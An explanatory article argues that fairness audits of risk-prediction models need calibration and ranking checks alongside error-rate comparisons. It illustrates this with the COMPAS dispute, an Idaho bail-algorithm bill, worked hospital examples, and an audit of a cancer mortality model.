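# Why fairness audits of prediction models need calibration and ranking checks as well as error rates

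## What does a fairness audit of a prediction model measure?

Banks, courts and hospitals use prediction models to estimate how likely a person is to default on a loan, commit a new crime or fall ill, and then act on the estimate. A fairness audit checks whether such a model works equally well for different groups of people, usually groups that the law protects, such as racial groups or men and women. For most tests, the auditor needs three facts about each person: what the model predicted, which group the person belongs to, and what happened later. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls these tests "oblivious" because they do not depend on which inputs the model uses or how it combines them. Auditors can often run only tests of this kind, because many developers keep their models and training data private.

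### From a score to a decision

Most of these models do not produce a decision. They produce a risk score, a predicted probability that the person will have the event, where the event is whatever the model predicts: a default, a diagnosis, a rearrest. Somebody then picks a threshold, and the model flags everyone whose score reaches it. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, write the rule as

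d(x) = 1 if s(x) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise,

where x stands for the facts about the person, s(x) for the score, t for the threshold and d(x) for the decision. They keep s(x) apart from r(x), the true risk, which is the actual probability of the event among people with those facts. The score only approximates the true risk, sometimes loosely, and some tools report a rank from 1 to 10 in place of a probability.

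Once the outcomes are known, each person falls into one of four cells, according to whether the model flagged them and whether the event occurred. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. One example comes from COMPAS, a commercial tool made by Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, where judges used them mainly to decide whom to release before trial, and matched the scores to later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more as a flag and a new arrest within two years as the event.

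| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, rearrested (true positives) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, not rearrested (false positives) | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, rearrested (false negatives) | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, not rearrested (true negatives) | 990 | 1,139 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the event whom the model flags. For Black defendants, that is 1,369 out of 1,901, or 72%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people without the event whom the model flags, which for Black defendants is 805 out of 1,795, or 45%. Positive predictive value is instead the share of flagged people who turn out to have the event. For Black defendants, that is 1,369 out of 2,174, or 63%. For white defendants, the three figures are 52%, 23% and 59%. The base rate, the share of the whole group that has the event, was 51% for Black defendants and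 39% for white defendants.

### Criteria for equal errors

Hardt, Price and Srebro gave the field two of its most common fairness criteria. Equalized odds requires that, among people with the same outcome, the decision should not depend on the group. For a yes-or-no prediction this means

Pr(flag | group A, outcome y) = Pr(flag | group B, outcome y), for y = 0 and y = 1.

The equation requires equal true positive rates across groups when y = 1 and equal false positive rates when y = 0. A perfect predictor always satisfies this criterion, which Hardt and colleagues consider an advantage. Equal opportunity is a weaker criterion that requires only equal true positive rates, so false positive rates can differ between groups.

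The term "equal opportunity" comes from cases where y = 1 is the good outcome. Hardt and colleagues have in mind borrowers who would repay, who should all have the same chance of getting a loan. In a court, the event is a bad one and a flag may mean jail, so equal treatment arguably matters most for people who would not reoffend, and the false positive rate measures how often they are wrongly flagged. Common usage nevertheless ties the term to the true positive rate whatever the event is. Dataiku's *Model fairness metrics*, a software tutorial, applies it to a model that predicts which customers will cancel. An auditor who reports "equal opportunity" should therefore state what the event is and what a flag does to a person. In a hospital, a flag may bring extra care, and then a low true positive rate harms the patients who needed that care and were not flagged.

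Some audits combine both kinds of mistake into one number, the balanced error rate, which is the average of the false positive rate and the false negative rate (equivalently, one minus balanced accuracy). The false negative rate is the share of people with the event whom the model misses, or one minus the true positive rate. The balanced error rate is useful when the event is rare, because a model that flags nobody is then right about almost everyone but still has a balanced error rate of 50%, the same as a coin toss.

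*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines "error rate balance", which is different from the balanced error rate, as equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates between groups. For a yes-or-no decision, this amounts to equalized odds. In ProPublica's COMPAS counts, the false positive rates for Black and white defendants differ by 21 percentage points and the false negative rates by 20. These differences run in opposite directions, so they nearly cancel when averaged into the balanced error rate, which is 36.4% for Black defendants and 35.6% for white defendants. An auditor who compared only the balanced error rate would have found almost no difference between the groups.

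### Three questions about one model

All of these criteria test whether the model's decisions are equally accurate in each group. An auditor can also look at the scores before anyone applies a threshold and check whether the same score means the same thing in each group. A model is calibrated within groups when people in each group with a score of s have the event at rate s. In an example from Corbett-Davies and Goel, Black and white loan applicants with an estimated 10% chance of default should default at similar rates.

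An audit can also measure how well the model ranks people, which matters most when a programme has few places and gives them to the people with the highest scores. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. For a within-group AUC, both people come from the same group. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same even if every score is twice as high as it should be.

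### The COMPAS dispute

In May 2016, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, mainly because its error rates differed by race. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had flagged 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants.

Northpointe responded by analyzing the same records with different measures. It argued that a flag was about equally reliable for both races, a property Chouldechova calls predictive parity. ProPublica's own table supports this, with predictive values of 63% and 59%. Northpointe also argued that the scores ranked defendants about equally well within each race. ProPublica's analysis also supports this claim. Its concordance, a measure closely related to the AUC that allows for differing lengths of follow-up, was 62.3% for Black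 defendants and 62.5% for white defendants. By Northpointe's own rule of thumb, though, values between 60% and 70% indicate only low to moderate accuracy.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) attributes the calibration argument to Northpointe, while Chouldechova credits a separate set of critics, Flores and colleagues. Chouldechova tested all of these claims on ProPublica's data. COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race, and it met predictive parity as long as the lowest score flagged was 5 or higher. Its false positive and false negative rates differed by race across the whole range of thresholds.

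ProPublica and Northpointe both described COMPAS correctly. The tool flagged 805 Black defendants who were not rearrested. They make up 45% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested and 37% of the Black defendants who were flagged. For white defendants, the corresponding shares are 23% and 41%. ProPublica compared the first pair of shares and found a large gap to the disadvantage of Black defendants, while Northpointe compared the second pair and found a small gap in the other direction. A better but still imperfect tool would not have settled the dispute, because Chouldechova proved that such a tool cannot have both predictive parity and equal error rates when base rates differ.

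In its reply to the company, ProPublica attributed the difference to whose position one takes. A judge who sees a defendant's score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, which is a question of predictive value. A defendant who is not going to reoffend wants to know the chance of being flagged anyway, which is the false positive rate. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) argues more generally that the two statistics express different ideas of fairness, so a dispute that looked technical was about which idea should govern. That seems right, since neither side's main figures were wrong.

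One of Northpointe's weaker secondary arguments was that ProPublica had inflated the false positive rate by grouping medium scores with high ones. A higher threshold does lower that rate for everyone, but it doesn't remove the disparity. When the reporters flagged only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged, up from about twice as likely.

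ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* misinterprets the likelihood ratio, which is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. The ratio was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, which ProPublica took to mean that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in ProPublica's own table, 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of Black defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much a higher score raises the odds of reoffending relative to the group's base odds, and Black defendants had a higher base rate.

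The reporters also made an error in building their two-year sample, which *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows left it with too large a share of reoffenders. Correcting the error lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%. It also changes the predictive values, so the 63% and 59% above are approximate. The false positive and false negative rates hardly change, and ProPublica's central finding stands.

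### Single tests in rules and guidance

The dispute reached lawmakers in 2019, when a committee of the Idaho House introduced a bill on the algorithms that courts use to set bail. As first drafted, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bil No. 118* (2019) would have barred any such algorithm from use in the state until a formal validation had shown it to be "free of bias". To meet that definition, an algorithm had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for people inside and outside protected classes, and its error rate had to be "balanced" between them. "Balanced" here describes a comparison between groups, not the metric called the balanced error rate.

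The bill's wording doesn't specify which rates it means, so an official could have passed or failed the same algorithm depending on how they read one sentence. If success and error both refer to overall accuracy, the two parts are redundant, and COMPAS in Broward County would have come fairly close to passing, with 64% of its predictions correct for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants. If success instead means predictive value and error means the false positive and false negative rates, the bill combined Northpointe's test with ProPublica's and would have banned practically every tool wherever base rates differ.

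The legislature dropped the clause. According to MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, opponents in committee worried that strict rules on bias would hold back reforms that depend on such tools. (Some advocates see risk assessment as one of the few ways to get people who cannot afford bail out of jail.) *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) reports that some witnesses also said the national debate did not apply to Idaho, and that one lawmaker questioned the objectivity of ProPublica's investigation. The Idaho Legislature's *House Amendment to H.B. No. 118* (2019), which Representative Chaney moved, replaced the whole original text with transparency duties. The final version, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118, As Amended, As Amended in the Senate* (2019), contains no fairness test, but it lets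 the public inspect the data and records behind a tool and lets defendants see how their own scores were calculated. The governor signed it on 28 March 2019.

Software companies still recommend single criteria. Google Cloud's *Evaluate model fairness*, a guide for banks that score their customers for money-laundering risk, recommends that they consider equalized odds, which it presents as one example of a measure. The bank chooses a threshold, computes the true and false positive rates for each group and compares them. This procedure doesn't check calibration or ranking.

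DataRobot, which sells tools for building and running models, has users pick one "primary fairness metric" from five options, none of which compares calibration curves or AUCs. A questionnaire suggests a metric for undecided users, but DataRobot's *Bias and Fairness* warns that the suggested metric is not necessarily the correct or only one. According to DataRobot's *Set up fairness monitoring*, alerts on a deployed model depend on the same primary metric, so the model could become miscalibrated for one group without triggering an alert. Dataiku likewise tells readers to decide which group metric is best to optimise.

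AWS's *Post-training Data and Model Bias Metrics* lists eleven measures, notes that no model can satisfy them all at once, and leaves the choice to human judgment and consultation with the people concerned. Most of the eleven come from the confusion matrix, so they depend on decisions made at a particular threshold. Research in medicine has a similar leaning. *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models* (Matos, Van Calster and colleagues, 2026) identified 63 fairness metrics, 33 of which depend on a threshold.

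## What can a comparison of error rates hide?

Imagine that a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will have a serious complication, and gives extra monitoring to the patients whom the model flags. The hospital treats two groups, A and B, with 1,000 patients each, and complications are twice as common in B. The model does not use group membership. It gives every patient one of two risk scores, 41% or 4%, and the hospital flags everyone with the higher one. (Real models produce many different scores, but two are enough to show the problem.)

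| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with the event | 100 | 200 |
| Patients with a score of 41% | 260, of whom 80 have the event | 320, of whom 160 have the event |
| Patients with a score of 4% | 740, of whom 20 have the event | 680, of whom 40 have the event |
| True positive rate | 80/100 = 0.80 | 160/200 = 0.80 |
| False positive rate | 180/900 = 0.20 | 160/800 = 0.20 |
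| Balanced error rate | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Actual risk at a score of 41% | 31% | 50% |
| Actual risk at a score of 4% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

An auditor who compares error rates will find no difference between the groups, because the model satisfies equal opportunity and equalized odds exactly. But both scores are too high for patients in A and too low for patients in B. Pooling the groups doesn't expose this either, because 240 of the 580 high scorers (41%) and 60 of the 1,420 low scorers (4%) have the event.

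The difference comes from the base rates. A flag multiplies the odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.80/0.20 = 4 in both groups. In group A, the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 4 to 9, a risk of 31%. In group B, they start at 1 to 4 and rise to 1 to 1, a risk of 50%.

How much this matters depends on how the hospital uses the score. Extra monitoring probably does little harm to a patient whose risk is 31%. But doctors might also use the score to choose patients for an operation that is worth its dangers only for those whose risk is at least 40%. If they trust the score, they would operate on all 260 high scorers in A, and on average the operation would do those patients more harm than good.

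*Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) gives a similar example with two groups whose base rates are 20% and 30%. The test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, but a positive result means a 50% risk in the group with the lower base rate and about 63% in the other.

### Averages that cancel

The balanced error rate can hide more than this, because it averages the false negative rate and the false positive rate. Suppose a different model has a false negative rate of 0.10 and a false positive rate of 0.30 in A, and the reverse in B. The balanced error rate is 0.20 in both groups. But the model misses 10 of the 100 patients in A who go on to have a complication, and 60 of the 200 in B. It also flags 270 patients in A who didn't need monitoring, against 80 in B. COMPAS had nearly equal balanced error rates for the same reason, since its false negative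 and false positive rates differed between groups in opposite directions.

Researchers use this average to measure fairness. *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* (2021) includes the difference in balanced accuracy among its four fairness metrics. It also includes equal opportunity and equalized odds, which would expose the gap.

Another common average has the opposite weakness. The average odds difference, which *FairBalance* (2021) describes, is the mean of the gap in true positive rates and the gap in false positive rates. It is zero whenever the two rates add up to the same total in each group. That can happen when a model is simply worse for one group in both respects, as in the second row here:

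| | Group A | Group B | Gap in balanced error rate | Average odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags more of everyone in A | TPR 0.90, FPR 0.30 | TPR 0.70, FPR 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Model is more accurate in A | TPR 0.90, FPR 0.10 | TPR 0.70, FPR 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |

An auditor can avoid both problems by reporting the true and false positive rates separately for each group.

### Unequal error rates from accurate scores

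An auditor can also make the reverse mistake and read unfairness into a gap that accurate scores produce. Suppose now that the hospital has a model whose scores are exactly right. Every patient has a risk of either 5% or 30%, the model reports it correctly, and the hospital flags everyone at or above a threshold of 20%. The groups differ only in how many patients have each risk. (B has 175 events in this example, not 200.)

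| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 5% risk | 800, of whom 40 have the event | 500, of whom 25 have the event |
| Patients with a 30% risk | 200, of whom 60 have the event | 500, of whom 150 have the event |
| True positive rate | 60/100 = 0.60 | 150/175 = 0.86 |
| False positive rate | 140/900 = 0.16 | 350/825 = 0.42 |

The model fails equal opportunity by 26 percentage points. An auditor might conclude that it neglects group A, although it treats any two patients with the same risk in the same way. More of A's complications happen to patients whose risk was low, simply because A has more low-risk patients. To match B's true positive rate, the hospital would have to flag about 514 of the 800 low-risk patients in A and none of the equally low-risk patients in B. (The balanced error rate would not have raised the alarm, since it is 0.28 in both groups.)

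A decision rule treats groups differently if it applies a different threshold to each, so unfair treatment shows up in decisions about people at the margin, whose risks are close to the threshold. But error rates average over everyone on each side of the threshold, including people far from it. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

The problem first came up in research on human decisions. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, credit the legal scholar Ian Ayres with the first detailed discussion, in 2002. In their example, police officers search any driver with at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. If each white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance, and each Black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance, then 75% of searches of white drivers succeed, compared with 50% of searches of Black drivers.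 The officers apply the same standard to everyone, but the lower success rate wrongly suggests that they search Black drivers on weaker grounds.

Comparing success rates can even suggest bias against the wrong group. In another hypothetical case, searches succeed for 39% of "red" drivers and 44% of "blue" drivers, which suggests bias against the red group. But the officers search blue drivers whose risk is at least 25%, and red drivers only if their risk is at least 30%. Simoiu and colleagues then analysed 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina, and found that comparing success rates can mislead in practice too.

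Corbett-Davies and Goel fitted their own model of violent reoffending to the Broward County data, where police rearrested 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants for a violent offence. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the model ranked people about equally well within each race. But at a single threshold of 25%, its false positive rate was much higher for Black defendants.

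The researchers then deliberately made the model worse by merging low-risk and high-risk Black defendants into larger and larger groups and giving everyone in a group its average risk. This pulled more and more scores below the threshold. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than chance. An auditor who checked only false positive rates would have approved this model and rejected the better original.

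A false positive rate can also fall when nobody is treated better. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine that prosecutors start to pursue minor drug offences, mostly against Black people, and that courts release these new defendants because they pose little risk of violence. The number of Black defendants wrongly detained stays the same, but the number who do not reoffend rises, so the false positive rate for Black defendants falls. The tool would then appear to treat Black people more fairly, even though the change in policy arguably harms them.

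I think this argument shows that a gap in error rates can't prove unfairness by itself, but it doesn't make the gap unimportant.

In the hospital example, 40% of A's complications happen to patients without monitoring, compared with 14% of B's. The hospital has good reason to look for better inputs, which might distinguish some of those 40 patients from the other 760 with the same score. The argument also depends on the scores being right, which the example assumes but an auditor of a real model has to check.

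### When the best possible model performs unequally

In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) work out more generally when accurate models perform unequally. They study the best possible predictor for a given set of inputs, which returns the true probability of the event among people with those inputs. Neither more data nor a better algorithm could improve on it.

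Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs, diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. In some graphs the model's inputs cause the outcome, as smoking causes heart disease, and in others the outcome causes the inputs, as a disease causes the symptoms that a doctor records. Unmeasured factors that are more common in one group than another affect the inputs or the outcome, but the graphs do not treat group membership itself as a direct cause of either.

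The table lists four basic ways groups can differ. Its last two columns show what the best predictor guarantees if it does not use group membership.

| Setting | What differs between groups | Equal true and false positive rates? | Same score, same risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each set of inputs is | Not guaranteed | Guaranteed |
| Outcome shift | The risk that goes with the same inputs | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
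| Label shift | The base rate, while people with the same outcome have similar inputs | Guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Presentation shift | How the outcome shows up in the inputs, while the base rate is the same | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |

Both hospital examples fit this table. The model with accurate scores of 5% and 30% is a case of covariate shift, so its error rates differ between groups even though its scores mean the same thing in each. The model with scores of 41% and 4% is a case of label shift, so its error rates are the same in each group but its scores mean different things. This second model is also the best possible one for a hospital that has only that one input and ignores group membership.

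If the best predictor uses group membership, the same score means the same risk for every group in all four settings, but error rates can still differ between groups in any of them. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that equal performance is an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect real differences between groups.

They propose that auditors add a "controlled" comparison to the usual one. The auditor chooses a variable that might explain the gap, reweights the whole population to match one group's distribution of that variable, and compares the model's performance on the reweighted population with its actual performance on that group. In the example with accurate scores, 80% of patients in A have a 5% risk and 20% have a 30% risk. Reweighting all 2,000 patients to that mix gives a true positive rate of 0.60, the same as in A, so the mix of risks explains the whole gap.

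The auditor can find the problem in the running example with the same method, by controlling for the score and looking at predictive value. Among all patients with a score of 41%, 41% have the event, but only 31% of those in A do. Reweighting can't remove that difference, because it is between patients with the same score.

Statisticians call this kind of check a conditional independence test. It tests whether group membership helps predict scores and outcomes among people with the same value of the chosen variable. Controlling for the inputs tests whether adding group membership would improve a prediction based on them, while controlling for the score tests whether a given score corresponds to the same risk in every group.

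Pfohl and colleagues first tried this on simulated data, where they knew the causal structure. For each setting, they generated 70,000 cases, trained models on 50,000 and tested them on the other 20,000. In the label shift simulation, the groups' base rates were 10% and 50%. The results generally matched the theory. Adding group membership improved predictions in every setting except covariate shift and one in which the inputs already revealed the group. Controlling for the inputs explained the gaps in average prediction error only in those two settings.

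They then used California census records for two tasks. The first was to predict whether a working adult earned more than $50,000 a year. It covered about 950,000 people, with base rates from 20% for Hispanic people to 50% for white people. The second was to predict whether a person on a low income had public health insurance. It covered about 729,000 people, with base rates from 29% for Asian people to 51% for Black people.

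An auditor who saw only unequal error rates could not have seen how the two tasks differed. For income, the inputs explained much of the gap between groups, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly. For insurance, the inputs generally did not explain the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group.

Pfohl and colleagues describe several limits of the method. Controlling for the inputs can hide a gap that comes from a badly fitted model. Under covariate shift, even a very poor model passes the controlled comparison if it ignores group membership. If the data leave out some kinds of people, both the usual comparison and the controlled one can mislead an auditor who doesn't know how the omission happened. The analysis also assumes that accurate prediction serves the fairness goal and that the recorded outcome is free of bias.

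### An audit of a cancer mortality model

*Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups* (2024) is an audit that shows how these issues arise in practice. Ganta, Kia and colleagues built a model at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York to predict whether a patient with cancer would die within 180 days. The hospital planned to use it to prompt doctors to talk with patients about their wishes for end-of-life care. The test data covered 43,274 patients, of whom 11.1% had died.

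The audit compared true positive rates, false positive rates and the share of patients flagged. It treated a ratio between 0.80 and 1.25 as evidence of no racial bias. All six pairs of racial groups met that standard on all three measures, and the article reports no statistical evidence of bias. Its results by group were:

| | Asian | Black | White | Other or unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 4,112 | 8,180 | 22,580 | 8,301 |
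| Base rate | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

The true positive rates are almost identical, but a flagged Asian patient has a 19% risk of death and a flagged Black patient has a 28% risk. The ratio of these predictive values is 0.68, well outside the audit's range, but the audit did not apply that range to predictive value. This resembles the running example, in which groups with similar error rates have different predictive values because their base rates differ.

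This gap does not show that the model is biased, because predictive values can differ even when every score is right, as in the police search example. To find out whether a given score means the same risk for Asian and Black patients, Ganta and colleagues would have had to compare predicted with observed deaths in each group, for example by using observed-to-expected ratios.

The accepted range is also wide. If the model caught 72% of deaths among Black patients, it could catch only 57.6% among white patients and still pass. It would then miss about 280 more of the 2,268 white patients in the test data who died than it actually did. The result even depends on whether the auditor compares true positive rates or false negative rates. The ratio of true positive rates would be 0.80, which passes, but the ratio of false negative rates would be 1.51, which fails.

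Ganta and colleagues say that the clinical leaders responsible for the tool chose the range by consensus, and acknowledge that any such cut-off is arbitrary. With a stricter range of 0.90 to 1.11, they found what they call mild deviations in a few comparisons, mostly involving Black patients.

The 0.80 threshold is best known from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment regulation. For hiring and similar decisions, the rule compares the rate at which an employer selects people from each group with the rate for the group with the highest rate. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise software developers for turning it into a general test of fairness. They write that even in employment cases, courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. The rule's origin gives no reason to treat 0.80 as a safe limit for missed deaths.

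Besides error rates, the audit compared AUCs, which were close, and F1 scores, which combine the true positive rate with predictive value. The article describes the F1 scores as similar too, but they range from 0.30 for Asian patients to 0.40 for Black patients, a ratio of 0.75.

Ganta and colleagues also had a sensible reason to prioritize equal opportunity. A false positive leads only to a conversation, which they think is unlikely to do harm, while a false negative could deny a patient important care at the end of life. Missed patients are a serious concern because most cancer patients from minority groups die without a documented conversation of this kind.

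They worry that repeated false alarms for one group could lead doctors to ignore the alerts, and they discuss this risk in terms of false positive rates. But doctors see only the patients the model flags, so they would notice the share of alerts that are wrong. That share is 81% for Asian patients and 72% for Black patients, even though the false positive rate is slightly lower for Asian patients.

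### What balanced training data does to the scores

The audit also doesn't check the size of the predicted risks in any group. Survivors far outnumbered deaths in the data, so Ganta and colleagues randomly removed survivors from the training set until the two were equal. A model trained on data in which half the patients die will give risk scores that are much too high for real patients unless somebody corrects them.

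Phelps, Lizotte and Woolford (2024), in *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification*, give the standard correction:

p = βs / (βs − s + 1),

where s is the score from the model trained on thinned data, β is the share of the larger class that the developer kept, and p is the corrected risk. The test data contain 4,798 deaths and 38,476 survivors. With the same proportions in training, β would be about 0.125. A score of 50% would then correspond to a risk of about 11%, and a score of 80% to about 33%.

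These figures are only a guide, because Ganta and colleagues used a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. Phelps and colleagues found the formula unreliable for random forests. They used it to correct forecasts of wildfires in Alberta, and the predicted number of fires varied with technical settings that should have made no difference. The highest number was more than 40% above the lowest. They recommend learning the correction from data instead.

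The inflation would not show up in error rates or AUCs, because the correction keeps the scores in the same order, and adjusting the threshold to match leaves the same patients flagged.

Other medical models show how large the effect can be. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients, with and without balancing. Balancing barely changed the AUC but generally made the predicted risks less accurate. One dataset, on coronary artery disease, has the same 11.1% event rate as the cancer data. Balancing it by removing patients without the disease lowered the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.75, but moved the calibration intercept, which should be zero, from 0.05 to −2.12. The predicted odds of disease were then roughly eight times too high.

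*The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* reports the same pattern for logistic regression, where the corrections did not improve AUC and caused the models to strongly overestimate risk. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) adds that for tree-based models, the damage from removing cases grows steeply as the event becomes rarer.

For patients who died, Ganta and colleagues trained the cancer model on records from the last 30 days of life, to sharpen the contrast with survivors. This makes the model's scores harder to interpret, because it learned what patients look like shortly before death but is meant to predict death up to 180 days ahead. If the test records were chosen the same way, as the article's description suggests, the reported true positive rates may overstate how well the model identifies patients with several months to live.

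The article reports no calibration results, either for the whole population or for any racial group. It cites its supplement only for a list of variables and a figure of the fairness metrics, and it mentions calibration methods as something to consider in future. Inflated scores may do little harm if doctors see only an alert, because the hospital can adjust its alert threshold to account for the inflation. But doctors who see the score itself could tell a patient with an 11% risk of dying within six months that the risk is 50%.

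## Do predicted risks mean the same thing in each group?

The cancer audit did not report calibration checks, which compare the risks a model predicts with the events that follow. In a fairness audit, the auditor runs these checks separately for each group. Some use only the group's average, while others cover every level of risk. Ben Van Calster, a medical statistician, and colleagues define four increasingly strict levels of calibration: mean, weak, moderate and strong. A model that meets one level also meets all the lower ones, but it can fail the next.

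### Average risk

Mean calibration, also called calibration-in-the-large, requires the average predicted risk to match the share of people who have the event. The usual measure is the observed-to-expected ratio:

O/E = number of events / sum of the risk scores

The sum of the scores is the number of events the model predicts. If the ratio of observed to predicted events is above 1, the model underpredicted risk, and if it is below 1, the model overpredicted it.

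In the running example, every patient has a score of 41% or 4% (41.4% and 4.2% before rounding), which gives these results:

| | Group A | Group B | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected events | 138.9 | 161.1 | 300 |
| Observed events | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Average predicted risk | 13.9% | 16.1% | 15% |
| Event rate | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| O/E ratio | 0.72 | 1.24 | 1.00 |

Group A has 28% fewer complications than the model predicts, and group B has 24% more. These errors cancel, so the predicted total for the whole hospital is exactly right.

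Errors can cancel within a group too. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a risk of 10% and another 500 a risk of 20%, when the true risks are 5% and 25%. It predicts 150 events and 150 occur, so the ratio of predicted to observed events is 1, although both scores are wrong.

*A machine learning framework supporting prospective clinical decisions* (Coombs, Orlando and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts which cancer patients will visit an emergency department within 60 days. Its bias assessment measured calibration with one number per group, a "calibration factor" that should be zero. The factor was 0.005 for white patients and −0.064 for Black patients. Coombs and colleagues concluded that the model appeared largely calibrated, since every 95% confidence interval included zero. But only about 1% of the patients were Black, so the interval for Black patients ran from −0.134 to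 0.011, which is too wide to rule out a large error.

### Intercept and slope

Weak calibration adds a check on the spread of the scores. The auditor fits a line that relates the observed risk p to the score s, with both on the log-odds scale:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × log(s / (1 − s))

Perfectly calibrated scores give a calibration slope, b, of 1 and an intercept, a, of 0. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too spread out, with high scores too high and low scores too low, which often happens when a model fits its training data too closely. A slope above 1 means that the scores are too close together. To estimate the calibration intercept, the auditor usually fixes b at 1. The estimate of a is then below 0 if the scores are too high overall and above 0 if they are too low.

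In the example with scores of 10% and 20%, the slope is about 2.3, so this check detects the errors that cancelled out in the average.

The running example has the opposite pattern. Its slope is exactly 1 in both groups, so an auditor who compared slopes alone would find no problem. Only the intercepts are wrong, at −0.46 in A and 0.35 in B. A patient's actual odds of a complication are 0.63 times the predicted odds in A and 1.42 times in B. These factors are the same at every score because only the starting odds differ between the groups.

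A model can have a perfect calibration intercept and slope and still misstate risks, because a straight line can't capture a curved relationship between predicted and observed risk. Suppose a model assigns risks of 20%, 50% and 80% to three sets of 100 patients, and 25, 40 and 85 of them have the event. The intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, but the model overstates risk by 10 percentage points for the patients given a 50% risk and understates it by 5 points for the rest.

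### The calibration curve

A calibration curve shows at which levels of predicted risk such errors occur. The auditor plots the observed event rate against the predicted risk, either by sorting people into bins with similar scores or by fitting a smooth curve. If predicted risks match observed rates at every level, the points lie on the diagonal. This is moderate calibration, and a model that achieves it in every group is calibrated within groups, as defined earlier. The model underpredicts risk where the points lie above the diagonal and overpredicts it where they lie below.

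In the running example, each group's curve has only two points. Group A's points, (4.2%, 2.7%) and (41.4%, 30.8%), are both below the diagonal. Group B's points, (4.2%, 5.9%) and (41.4%, 50.0%), are both above it. A single curve for the whole hospital would lie exactly on the diagonal, so the auditor has to draw a separate curve for each group.

The same problem can recur within a group. A's curve could lie on the diagonal even if the model overstated the risk of A's women and understated that of A's men. Strong calibration rules this out by requiring the predicted risk to be right for every combination of characteristics. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*, write the condition with a tolerance δ. A model fails if the data contain people with characteristics x for whom

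|predicted risk(x) − true risk(x)| > δ.

Auditors cannot directly confirm that predicted risks are correct for every combination of characteristics, because most combinations belong to only a few people. Van Calster and colleagues treat this standard, called strong calibration, as an ideal and moderate calibration as the realistic goal.

### Expected calibration error

Machine learning researchers often reduce the curve to one number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort people into bins by score, take the absolute gap between the event rate and the average score in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

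ECE = Σ (n_k / N) × |event rate in bin k − average score in bin k|

Here n_k is the number of people in bin k and N is the total. (The result also depends on the choice of bins and tends to be too high in small samples.)

The gaps are absolute, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel between bins. But the absolute value also removes the direction of the error, which a fairness auditor most needs to know. In the running example, the ECE is 3.9 percentage points in both A and B, and zero for the whole hospital. An auditor who compared the two groups' ECEs would find no difference, although the model overpredicts for one group and underpredicts for the other.

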